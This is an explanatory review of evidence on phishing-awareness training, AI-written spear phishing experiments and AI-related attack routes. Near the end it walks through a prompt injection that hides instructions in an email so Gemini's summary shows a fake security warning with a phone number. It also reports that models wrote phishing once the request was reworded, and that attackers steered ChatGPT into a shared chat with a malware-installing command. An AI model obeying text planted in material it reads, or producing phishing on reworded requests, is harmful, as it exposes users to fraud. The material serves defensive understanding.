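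When one employee reports a phishing email, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox, but the trial did not measure reporting. Scott Currie, the hospital's security chief, told HealthTech that more employees now forward suspicious emails, as their training recommends, though Currie also credits news coverage and people's own experience of scams. Currie has kept the simulated phishing, arguing that even a marginal benefit helps keep the conversation going, and has added live sessions for particular departments. A session might cover, for example, an email from a supplier's hacked account asking for bank details. The trial did not test sessions like these, but Ho and colleagues say that live teaching might work much better, if employers can afford it.

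Ho and colleagues would rather employers spent the money on technical measures, especially hardware login keys and password managers, much as the Hacklore signatories recommend. These measures protect employees who have clicked a phishing link, as most in the trial eventually did.

Finally, the emails came from a library of ready-made templates, and the trial took place in 2023, before most AI-written phishing. In a survey reported in *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026), 44% of security professionals said an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year. They may often be guessing, since it is hard to tell whether AI wrote an email. AI weakens the tip about spelling and grammar, and it also makes it easy to write a different lure for each employer. The choice of lure mattered most in San Diego, where a generic template about holidays fooled 3 in 10 people, so a fraudster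 with a good lure hardly needed AI.

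## Why other phishing training studies report different results

In San Diego, Ho and colleagues found that training prevented between 9 and 17 clicks for every 1,000 people who got a phishing email. Other researchers have reported that training halves the number of people who fall for phishing, makes no difference, or makes people click more. Much of this disagreement is explained by whether a study had an untrained control group. Most of the rest depends on whether the researchers measured knowledge or behavior, and how long after the training they measured it.

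### Trials in which training did nothing, or did harm

The most pessimistic result comes from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), which followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance, transport and IT company for 15 months from July 2019. Each employee got eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, were sent to a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. The page explained the test and the cues they had missed, and included a video and quizzes. The other half saw no such page.

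The half with training clicked 3,593 times and the half without it 3,087 times. Each half got about 59,000 emails, so the failure rates were roughly 6.1% and 5.2%. The trained half made about nine more clicks per 1,000 emails, a difference about as large as the lower San Diego estimate but in the opposite direction. The gap in dangerous actions was larger, with 2,730 in the trained half and 2,155 in the untrained half, a difference of 27%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance in a trial of this size.

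People could skip the San Diego lessons as easily as the page, so that can't explain why the San Diego trial found a small benefit and the other trial a small harm. Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the page had stopped a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people who got the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is plausible but not well established.

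Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training that people had to complete before the phishing test. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm completed the experiment. One group watched videos and took a quiz, another did the same and then practised on sample emails, and a control group got its training only after the study. Everyone then received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 9.8% in the control group and 10.5% among trained staff, but the difference was not statistically significant.

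The trial was less powerful than its total of 12,511 suggests, because only 462 people were in the control group. The firm needed most staff to take their annual training on time. Only about 45 people in the control group clicked, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to about 3.5 points more. The San Diego gap of 1.7 points would fit inside that range. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit but not against a small one, so the title is too strong.

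The small control group may also explain why an earlier result from the project shrank in the full data. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster covering about 4,000 employees, found that interactive training increased reporting of suspicious emails by 37% compared with the control group. In the full data the increase was from 8.9% to 9.9%, a relative increase of about 11%, which was not significant. If the control group was the same share of the staff in the poster as in the paper, it had about 150 people, of whom perhaps 13 reported the email, so a few more or fewer reports would have changed the 37% figure substantially.

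### Studies that compare before and after

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) reported much more encouraging results in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. During 2024, they sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to just over 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of one European group. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action, such as clicking on a link or submitting personal information, fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

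Training in these companies was mandatory. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before going back to normal work, and Tóth and colleagues present this as the important difference from the voluntary page that Lain and colleagues tested. But all 20 companies ran the programme, so there was no untrained control group, and the 4.2% can be compared only with the January result and an industry average from KnowBe4.

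Differences in email difficulty and staff absences could also have lowered the rate. The 31 emails ranged from a fake notification that fooled 36% of recipients to two that fooled nobody, so if the later ones were easier to spot, the rate would have fallen even if staff had learned nothing. Lure difficulty alone can produce a drop of this size. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 15.0% of people clicked on hard lures and 7.0% on easy ones. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many staff were on holiday and ignored their email.

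Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, and credit the immediate feedback. Some simple arithmetic casts doubt on that. Suppose that nobody learns anything, that everyone gets ten emails, and that each email has the same 5.1% chance of fooling each person, which was the average over the year. The share of victims who fail only once is then

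$$\frac{10 \times 0.051 \times 0.949^{9}}{1 - 0.949^{10}} \approx 0.78$$

Even if the training had no effect, 78% of victims would never repeat the mistake. The real figure is lower, presumably because some people are easier to fool than others.

The study contains one hint that experience matters. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of staff but about 25% of those fooled, so they were at least three times as likely to be fooled as their colleagues. Training may have protected the others, but newcomers also don't yet know what a normal email from the personnel department looks like, and they would learn that without a course.

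The training companies' much larger claims, such as KnowBe4's fall from more than 30% to under 5%, also lack an untrained control group.

### Lessons or reminders?

Besides teaching people, a phishing test reminds them that phishing exists and may make them worry about what their boss will think. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to separate these effects at a Swiss company with around 60,000 employees. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 staff over six weeks in 2021 and varied what happened after someone entered login details on the fake site. The table shows four of the nine groups and covers only people who failed at least once.

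| What followed a failure | People who failed | Clicked on all three emails | Entered login details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| A training page at once | 151 | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| A warning email the next morning | 136 | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| An email the next morning requiring training within a week | 146 | 5.5% | 0.0% |

The warning email told people that they had failed a test and that another failure would mean compulsory training, and it also went to their manager. It contained no lesson, but it worked at least as well as the immediate training page and was better at preventing further clicks. The page reduced the number of people who entered login details but had no significant effect on clicks.

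Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, not the teaching. That fits the San Diego result, where four different lessons had nearly identical effects. But the warning also included a threat and was copied to the employee's boss, and the researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder on its own. The numbers are also small. The 7.9% in the group that heard nothing is ten people, and the 0.7% is one.

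Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, found something similar in a controlled experiment with three simulated emails at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. The simulated phishing helped, but the timing and content of the training made no significant difference. People often cite this study in favour of training, which is fair if "training" includes the simulated emails, but it is poor support for the idea that people need better lessons.

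Another part of the 15-month trial, which did not involve lessons, also supports the idea that a prompt matters more than an explanation. Lain and colleagues randomly gave some staff a warning banner on top of the simulated emails. Staff without banners clicked 3,964 times. Those with a short banner, which said only that the email looked suspicious, clicked 1,427 times. Those with a detailed banner that listed the reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address, clicked 1,289 times, which was not significantly fewer.

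A cut of about two thirds is much larger than any that training has achieved in a controlled trial. However, the company put banners only on its own fake emails, so there were no false alarms. A real filter would also flag some legitimate messages, and people would learn to ignore some of its warnings.

### Why the same people click again

Employers often keep lists of repeat clickers because they think these people have a bad habit that training should break. Hydari and colleagues tested this idea by examining whether clicking on one simulated phishing email, and seeing the training page that followed, changes a person's chance of clicking on the next. They used records of 19,341 university employees and 17 phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020.

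Simply comparing people who clicked with people who didn't would be misleading, because some people already click more than others. A person's history also affects whether they click now, and so whether they get another lesson. Hydari and colleagues adjusted for the first problem using information such as a person's department and whether they clicked on the first email they got. For the second, they gave more weight to behaviour that was unusual given the person's record, to make clickers and non-clickers more comparable.

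| What the estimate adjusts for | Increase in the chance of clicking on the next email |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 11.6 points |
| Changing history | 9.8 points |
| Stable differences between people | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

They treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the plausible limits, because the method that handles both problems may not remove all the stable differences between people. They also conclude that these differences, not the effects of the last click, explain most repeat clicking. That is true at the lower limit, where stable differences account for 88% of the unadjusted 11.6 points, but not at the upper limit, where they account for about 39%. The safer conclusion is that stable differences matter a lot and that a list of repeat clickers is mainly a list of people who were already at higher risk.

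Even the lower limit is above zero, so clicking seems to make people slightly more likely to click again. The study provides much weaker evidence on whether the training helps or backfires, because everyone who clicked saw a training page, so there were no untrained clickers to compare them with. Without the training, they might have done worse.

### Knowing the rules and using them

Studies that test people's knowledge mostly find that training works very well. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), a meta-analysis from Leiden University, combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training, not all of it about phishing. It reports each effect as *d*, the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores vary.

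For knowledge, attitudes and other things that are supposed to lead to safer behaviour, *d* was 1.02, a big effect that means the average trained person outscores about 85% of untrained people. For behaviour itself, *d* was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the average effect could be zero or substantial. Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* adds that no training method, such as games or presentations, was significantly better than the others.

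Even 0.36 looks generous beside the San Diego trial. A standard formula converts a change in odds into *d*. Trained people there had 9.5% lower odds of clicking, which gives

$$d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \times \left|\ln 0.905\right| \approx 0.055$$

The average effect on behaviour in the meta-analysis is more than six times as large, probably in part because some of its 33 studies of behaviour relied on what people said they did. Weak study designs may be another reason. An earlier review of 142 papers, *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2023), found that most evaluations reported benefits. But the most common design was a test before and after training, samples were often small, and many of the people tested were not employees.

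Laboratory studies also make phishing easier to spot, because volunteers asked to sort real emails from fake ones already know that some are fake. At work, people have to become suspicious without being prompted, which is the hardest part. Cybersecurity Dive quotes researchers who tested a phishing awareness video in 2008 and warned that their results were a best case because participants were thinking about security.

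In the Swiss study, some people who knew the rules still fell for phishing emails. Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 volunteers, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests. Almost none had read the training page. Most who had read it said they already knew what it taught, and one recited its "golden rules", including to distrust sites without HTTPS. (That rule is out of date, for the same reason as the padlock.) Yet these people had fallen for every email in the study, which they blamed on the volume of email and the pressure to get through it.

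These employees therefore probably don't lack knowledge, which would explain why making people study doesn't seem to help much. In the same experiment, compulsory training made no significant difference for people who had failed twice, though there were only about 20 of them. Researchers at Harvard and its affiliated health system ran a larger test. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they sent 20 rounds of simulated phishing to more than 5,400 healthcare workers and, after the fifteenth, required training for everyone who had clicked at least five times. Those people remained more likely to click than their colleagues.

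### How quickly training wears off

In a study presented in 2020, which Cybersecurity Dive also describes, people were better at telling fraudulent emails from real ones straight after training and four months later, but the improvement was gone by six months. If that is typical, an employee who takes a course every January loses the benefit by July. The study tested whether people could recognise phishing when asked to, so the effect on everyday behaviour may fade sooner.

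Lain and colleagues suggest that alertness fades, which could help to reconcile their two studies. In the earlier one, which found harm, people got eight emails in 15 months, or about one every eight weeks. In the later one, which found some benefit, they got three in six weeks. Tests in San Diego came monthly, between those two rates, and produced a small benefit. But the trials used different emails and lessons, and none randomly varied how often tests arrived, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

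Frequent tests could also make real attacks easier by teaching people to expect a harmless test. Some of the Swiss interviewees believed that suspicious emails at work were nearly always tests. One, who had fallen for two of the three tests, was confident they had never received a real phishing email. Another was sure that both emails were bad and opened them anyway.

### What this means for teaching cues

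Most phishing lessons teach people to look for cues, and the trials give three reasons to expect little from that. First, the emails that fool the most people contain few cues. Rozema and Davis rated their phishing emails on the Phish Scale, a measure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The scale combines a count of visible cues, such as misspellings and odd addresses, with a rating of how well the story fits the recipient's work. Emails rated hard to detect have few cues and a story that fits.

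At the financial technology firm, training may have helped more with hard lures than with easy ones. Its effect was 9 to 10 points more favourable for hard lures, and trained people seem to have clicked on easy ones more than untrained people did. If people had learned to spot flaws, one would expect the opposite. The result also depends on the roughly 170 people in the control group who would have got a hard lure, so it may not hold up.

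Another reason is that people did not avoid the tricks they had just fallen for. Hydari and colleagues coded each simulated email for five persuasion cues: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and a reference to something inside the university. They measured the overlap between one email and the next as the number of cues in both, divided by the number of cues in either. For example, if one email uses authority and urgency and the next uses authority and curiosity, the overlap is one third.

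People did worst when the next email used the same trick as the last one, though they should have done best if the lesson had taught them to recognise it. A previous click raised the chance of another by 4.1 points when the two emails had no cues in common, and by 11.1 points when the cues were identical. People may be vulnerable to particular stories, so that someone whose job is to process invoices keeps opening them even after the lesson.

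The third reason is that the lessons differed. Training pages that marked the giveaways on the email, as San Diego's tailored lessons also did, were associated with slightly more repeat clicking. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained the mental shortcut behind the mistake did better, especially if they also asked people to report suspicious messages. When a page did both, a click barely raised the chance of another. However, the university did not assign the pages at random, and it used the emotional ones only after emails that played on curiosity, which people were less likely to fall for repeatedly anyway. The finding should be tested in a randomized trial before anyone redesigns a course around it.

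The people who fell for easy lures could have seen the flaws if they had looked, so these results don't show that cues are uninformative. But a rule that requires looking for flaws is of little use to someone who is clearing a full inbox and has no reason to stop and check.

### Reporting suspicious emails

Training may be more useful if it aims to get people to report phishing, since a single report can be enough to protect everyone else.

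In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave staff a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. Staff reported about 9% of the simulated phishing emails and showed no sign of tiring of it. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From this, the researchers estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very likely come within five minutes.

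Reports don't have to be very accurate either. About 68% were correct, and software sorted out most of the rest. More than 21,000 people had the button, but the IT department had to check only about 1.5 emails a day by hand. In the last five months, reports of real phishing emails led to the discovery of 252 campaigns, which together had sent the company 28,830 emails.

Reporting can still be too slow. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 lures that people clicked on and reported. The first report came before the first click for 9 of them, typically by about half an hour. For the other 8, someone clicked before anyone reported the email, so if the emails had been real, the security team might also have had to deal with an exposed account.

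There is little evidence so far that lessons increase reporting. In the financial technology firm, the reporting rate was 9.7% among trained staff and 8.9% in the control group, not a significant difference. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of reporting the next email by about 0.8 percentage points. Offering a box of chocolates for correct reports made no difference in the Swiss experiment, and almost all the interviewees said it would not influence them. Feedback looks more promising, because people in the 15-month trial who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more.

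Kari Kostiainen, who worked on both of the Lain studies, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies could focus on reminders and reporting instead of on tricking people. Lain and colleagues propose a version that would work like a fire drill, with an email that openly says it is a test and asks people to practise reporting it. This would keep the reminder without fooling anyone first. Outside work, the nearest equivalent to the company's button for reporting phishing is the one in services such as Gmail, but people at home usually have no security team to phone afterwards.

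## "Check the sender and the spelling": email that AI writes or summarises

People at home judge an email by what they can see, and they usually learn to check the sender and the spelling first. AI can undermine both checks, because fraudsters can use it to write an email and recipients can use it to summarise one without reading it.

### Experiments with AI-written phishing

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of phishing emails on 112 volunteers. Ordinary phishing emails fooled 19% to 28% of recipients, emails written by a GPT model fooled 30% to 44%, and emails that people designed using a checklist of persuasion techniques fooled 69% to 79%.

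By autumn 2024, AI had caught up. For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities by offering a $5 gift card. (Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient.) The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails, and the researchers did not mention phishing. An AI tool looked each person up on the web, usually read two to five pages about them, and wrote a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading language model, used the profile to write an email, typically inviting the person to work on something close to their own research.

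| Email | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited until mail filters let it through | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Individual emails by AI | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Individual emails by AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The gap between AI and ordinary spam is too large to be a fluke, even in groups this small. The evidence that AI matched the experts is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group runs from about 35% to 71%, and a formatting error changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, the emails with the error did better, with 8 clicks, while the 13 without it got 5, or 38%.

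The volunteers had signed up to receive emails, so they were probably more willing to click than people at work. But some may never have seen the email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), who first described the experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, noted that only 60 of the 101 volunteers either clicked or claimed their gift within a week.

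Afterwards, the researchers asked people why they had or had not clicked. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion, because the emails came from a domain the researchers had set up. People trusted the presentation of the AI and expert emails equally, so spelling, grammar and layout did not reveal which emails AI had written. About 40% of the answers in the two AI groups mentioned personal details as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the spam group. Checking the sender therefore helped somewhat, but more than half of the people in the AI groups still clicked.

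AI's clearest advantage is cost. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, while the AI tool did the same work for about four cents. They estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but this is much less certain than the click rates, because they had no good data on how often a click leads to a payment and borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing. They also left out the time a fraudster needs to turn a click into money.

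### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes the later test, in which 108 older people from a seniors' community and a computer club in California each got one to three AI-written emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, which is about 4.5% of the 268 emails.

Meta's AI wrote one of the emails, which offered free coffee at a charity event. The researchers had told the model to use fewer than 75 words, avoid stock phrases and keep the tone calm. The email contained no threats, deadlines or mistakes, so a reader checking for the usual warning signs would have found none.

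The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show that AI works better on older people. The lower click rate also doesn't show that older people are harder to fool, because the sample email contained nothing personal except a name, whereas the university volunteers got emails about their own work. Heiding and Lermen also think their volunteers were unusually careful, because they knew they were in a study of emails and got several within days.

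The emails that Meta's model wrote fooled people in 8 of 91 attempts, while those from DeepSeek's model fooled nobody in 40. The emails also used different lures, so the gap may be due to the lures rather than the models.

### Personal details matter more than good prose

In a much larger experiment, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Their paper, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, separates the effect of AI authorship from that of personalisation.

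| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |
| Same for everyone, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, because they divide by the number sent.)

When everybody got the same email, AI did no better than a person. Personalised emails worked better, and a security researcher who spent seven minutes on each target did more than twice as well as the AI. But the AI took only about 45 seconds per email, and each one cost about three cents.

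BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, reports that phishing emails personalised by AI had 2.4 times the click rate of generic ones. This probably overstates the effect of personalisation, because only employees with information about themselves online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. Czybik and colleagues did send generic emails to about 600 of the employees who had information online, and on average about 5.9% of them clicked. The click rate for emails personalised by AI was about 1.8 times that figure.

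Other features of the experiment probably made the AI look weaker than it is. The researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware, and in an informal trial they found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles. The university had also warned staff a week beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming.

A larger web presence did not make people easier to fool. The third of employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of the others. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles into vague emails but reused the few concrete facts in short profiles. A better model might not have this problem.

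*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also linked personal details to lower suspicion, using emails that AI wrote from public social media data. Participants rated 35 AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails. Emails seemed less suspicious the more personal they were (correlation −0.49) and the more credible their sender was (−0.44). Participants had been asked to judge the emails, so their ratings are weaker evidence of behaviour than clicks would be.

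An email that misspells the name of the bank it claims to come from is still suspicious, but good writing is no longer evidence that an email is genuine.

### How much phishing does AI write?

News reports often quote click rates that seem to come from real attacks. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* cites Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, which gave rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for standard attempts. The experiment with 101 volunteers found exactly the same rates, so the report's figures are almost certainly not independent evidence. The headline also contrasts AI with human phishing, but emails written by human experts in the experiment had a 54% click rate too.

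In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) overstated the rise from 12% to 54% as a "450% increase in click-through rates". The rate became 4.5 times as high, which is a 350% increase.

The share of phishing that AI writes is hard to measure. Microsoft can count emails with QR codes because the code is in the message, but a fluent email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Microsoft's data are more informative about volume and methods. The company screened an average of 5.2 billion emails a day between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026). It detected 7.6 billion phishing emails from April to June, or roughly 1.6% of the emails it would have screened in those months at that rate. That was fewer than the 8.3 billion of the previous quarter, so AI writing had not yet produced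 a surge in phishing. Volume rose sharply at the end of the next quarter, as Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reported in November, but that rise could have many causes.

Some recent attacks look as if tailoring emails has become easy. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* describes an automated campaign on 1 June that reached more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organisations in under three hours, an average of fewer than two people per organisation. The emails impersonated sales executives asking for customer data, and then chief executives asking for their salary to be paid into a new account. The campaign may not have used AI, however, because ordinary software could have filled in the names from a list.

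The campaign is an example of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to redirect money or obtain information. Microsoft counted 10.7 million such attacks in the first quarter of 2026, and in 82% to 84% of them the first email was ordinary conversation meant to build a relationship, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. An email that only asks whether someone is at their desk has no link to hover over and few words that could be misspelled.

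### What the sender's address can show

The sender line of an email has two parts, a display name and an address. Anyone can type a bank's name as the display name, and many phone apps show only this part. The address is harder to fake because a domain's owner can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail and add a digital signature to each message, and the recipient's mail provider can check both. If the owner and the provider both enforce these checks, a fraudster cannot simply send email from the bank's address.

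The checks establish which domain sent the email, but not who controls the domain or the account, or whether that person is honest.

| How the fraudster sends the email | What a careful look at the address shows |
|---|---|
| A false display name on an unrelated address | The mismatch, if the app displays the address |
| A lookalike domain, which the fraudster has registered | A mismatch only to someone who knows the right address |
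| A colleague's or supplier's hijacked account | Nothing wrong, because the address is genuine |
| A legitimate service, such as a file-sharing site | Nothing wrong, because the service really did send it |

Lookalike domains are cheap; Heiding and colleagues estimate that fresh domains cost about one cent per email. The researchers in Braunschweig set up domains to match academic themes such as conferences and training courses, and let a model choose the most suitable sender for each person. Such an address doesn't have to imitate a real one, because a lecturer doesn't know what address an unfamiliar conference should have.

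Checking the sender doesn't help when an email comes from a hijacked account, because the name and address are correct and the message may even appear below a real exchange from last week. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested AI-written phishing between colleagues in a large organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, AI-written emails can be as effective in such tests as ones that people write.

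A fraudster can also open an account with a file-sharing or invoicing company and have the company email the victim. The email is then genuine, and the deception is in the document or the accompanying note. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise* (2026) lists legitimate platforms among the means criminals increasingly use to get past email defences.

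Organisations sometimes switch off the protection themselves by setting their mail filter to let through anything from a particular domain, for example so that invoices don't end up in the spam folder. In its review of July to September 2026, Microsoft warned about the risks of such overrides after criminals forged the domains of familiar business services. An employee who checks the sender of such a forged email sees the address they expect.

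A wrong address is still good evidence of fraud, and it was the most common reason for suspicion in Heiding's experiment. But fraudulent messages can also come from the correct address, so a match is only weak evidence that a message is honest. Unfamiliar addresses are often legitimate, as Wisniewski's count of Microsoft's own domains showed. Heiding and Lermen propose digital identity systems that would let recipients verify who sent a message. These would help against false names and lookalike addresses, but someone using a colleague's stolen account would probably pass that check too.

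### A false warning in an email summary

Many mail programs now offer to summarise messages, which introduces a different weakness. To produce a summary, the software gives a language model an instruction, such as "summarise this email", together with the text of the email. The model receives both as text and cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from the material it is meant to work on. If the email contains something that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, which is why prompt injection works.

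Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, described how this worked with Google's assistant. A researcher had reported the flaw to 0din, a programme run by Mozilla that pays people who find weaknesses in AI systems. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking email and adds an instruction in white text on a white background, or hides it in some other way.
2. The recipient opens the email and sees only the ordinary part.
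3. The recipient clicks on "Summarize this email", and Gemini reads the hidden part along with the rest.
4. Gemini adds a security warning to its summary, as the hidden text told it to.

TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) describes an example in which the warning gave a support number to call and claimed that someone had compromised the user's Gmail password. The email needed no links or attachments.

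Checking the sender does not help here, because the warning appears to come from Google, through Google's own button. Checking the original email does not help much either, since its visible text may be a harmless newsletter. Spelling is no guide, because Gemini writes the summary. The best remaining clue is that the summary mentions something, such as a stolen password, that the email's visible text does not. But few people would think to compare the two while worrying about their account, and those who use summaries to avoid reading emails would have to read them.

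Google replied that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in real attacks. That is somewhat reassuring, because Google can search emails for hidden text. Victims' reports would be unreliable evidence, because someone who called the number would remember a warning from Google and have no reason to suspect the email. Figueroa notes that similar attacks on Gemini were reported in 2024 and that the technique still worked after Google introduced countermeasures.

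Some of those countermeasures do not fit this attack. Google (2025) explained in June 2025 that Gemini removes suspicious web addresses from its summaries and asks users to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. But a false warning with a phone number contains no web address. Gemini only displays the summary, which needs no confirmation, and the user takes the harmful step by calling the number.

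Filtering out hidden text would stop this trick, but prompt injection can take other forms. Heiding and Lermen cite a public contest in which attackers eventually beat all of the several advanced defences protecting AI email assistants. The accounts of the Gemini flaw describe a demonstration, not a criminal campaign with known victims. But attackers are taking an interest in AI systems, and Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report* has a chapter on "AI as the new attack surface".

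### Do better filters make the user's check unnecessary?

One could argue that this matters little because mail filters stop most phishing before anyone sees it, and AI can improve the filters. Heiding and colleagues provide some support for that argument. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97% of the phishing emails, including all those written by AI, and none of the legitimate ones.

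Eighteen honest emails are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A model that wrongly flags 15% of honest emails would have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. Even a 1% rate would be a problem. At the base rate used earlier, about half of the flagged emails would be honest, and customers would soon complain if their provider hid that many. Providers therefore have reason to let doubtful emails through. The results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails the volunteers received.

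Cost is another constraint. Heiding and colleagues put the price of screening 1,000 emails with a language model at $3 to $9. At the lower price, screening Microsoft's 5.2 billion emails a day would cost more than $15 million. A provider could use a cheaper filter first and send only doubtful emails to the model, but that filter would have to identify the doubtful ones correctly.

The commercial filter in Braunschweig flagged only 1 of the researchers' 3,949 emails when they tested it. (For the experiment itself, they had set the filter to let everything through.) This is a harsh test, because filters also learn from users' reports and from domains that fraudsters use repeatedly, and a new campaign provides neither. Czybik and colleagues say that the filter could have caught their emails by sender name once the pattern was known. But AI can vary the wording of every email, and attackers can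 test their drafts on the same models that defenders use.

Filters also can't always identify phishing from the text alone, because a phishing email and an honest one can have the same wording. Whether an invitation to a research project is honest, for example, depends on whether the project exists. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for an "email".

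Filters make the user's check less important for bulk phishing, but they also make its warnings less accurate. Suppose a filter removes 9 of the 10 frauds among 1,000 emails, and the recipient then applies the rule from the earlier example, which catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 10% of honest emails. The rule still raises 99 false alarms, but only one fraud is left to catch, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are right, compared with 7% before. The remaining fraud is also likely to have a plausible sender and clean prose, so the rule would probably catch it less than 80% of the time.

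Neither a filter nor careful reading stopped one of the older volunteers, an 85-year-old retired physician, from clicking on a test email. He told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

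## "Avoid downloads": shared AI chats that tell people to paste a command

Some attacks involve no email at all, so there is no sender or spelling to check. People also learn not to open unexpected attachments or install programs from places they don't know. In December 2025, a Mac user did neither of those things and still infected the computer with software that steals passwords. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, it happened like this:

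1. The user searched Google for how to clear disk space on a Mac.
2. Near the top of the results were links to two conversations with AI chatbots, one on ChatGPT's website and one on the website of Grok, a rival chatbot.
3. The user clicked on the ChatGPT link, which opened a shared chat, a conversation that someone else had made public through ChatGPT's sharing feature. It had neat numbered steps and assurances that they would not affect personal data.
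4. The steps were to open Terminal, a program on every Mac that runs typed commands, and paste in a line of text.
5. The command fetched a script from the attacker's server. The script asked for the Mac's password, and the user typed it in.
6. With the password, the script took control of the Mac and installed the malware, called AMOS.

AMOS steals passwords and cookies saved in browsers, passwords from the Mac's own password store, and data from cryptocurrency wallets. It also replaces two wallet apps with fakes that ask for the recovery phrase, which is enough to empty the wallet. Some cookies keep people logged in to their accounts, so a thief who copies them may not need a password or a second proof of identity. Multi-factor authentication, one of the Hacklore signatories' four recommendations, therefore protects less here than it does against phishing.

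The conversation was a real one between the attacker and ChatGPT. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a similar attack that used a fake guide to installing Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The attackers steered ChatGPT into writing the guide and removed the earlier part of the conversation before sharing it.

### Which rules did the victim break?

The victim broke none of the familiar ones.

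| Rule | What the victim met |
|---|---|
| Stick to websites you know | A page on ChatGPT's real website |
| Don't open unexpected attachments | No email and no attachment |
| Don't install programs from unknown sources | No installer, only a line of text to copy |
| Check the sender | No sender, because the victim began with a search |
| Take security warnings seriously | No warning |

The victim did download something, because the command fetched the malware, but the download looked like copying and pasting. The Mac's own check didn't help either. As Microsoft explains, macOS normally inspects an app from the web before first opening it, but doesn't inspect scripts that people download and run through Terminal in the same way.

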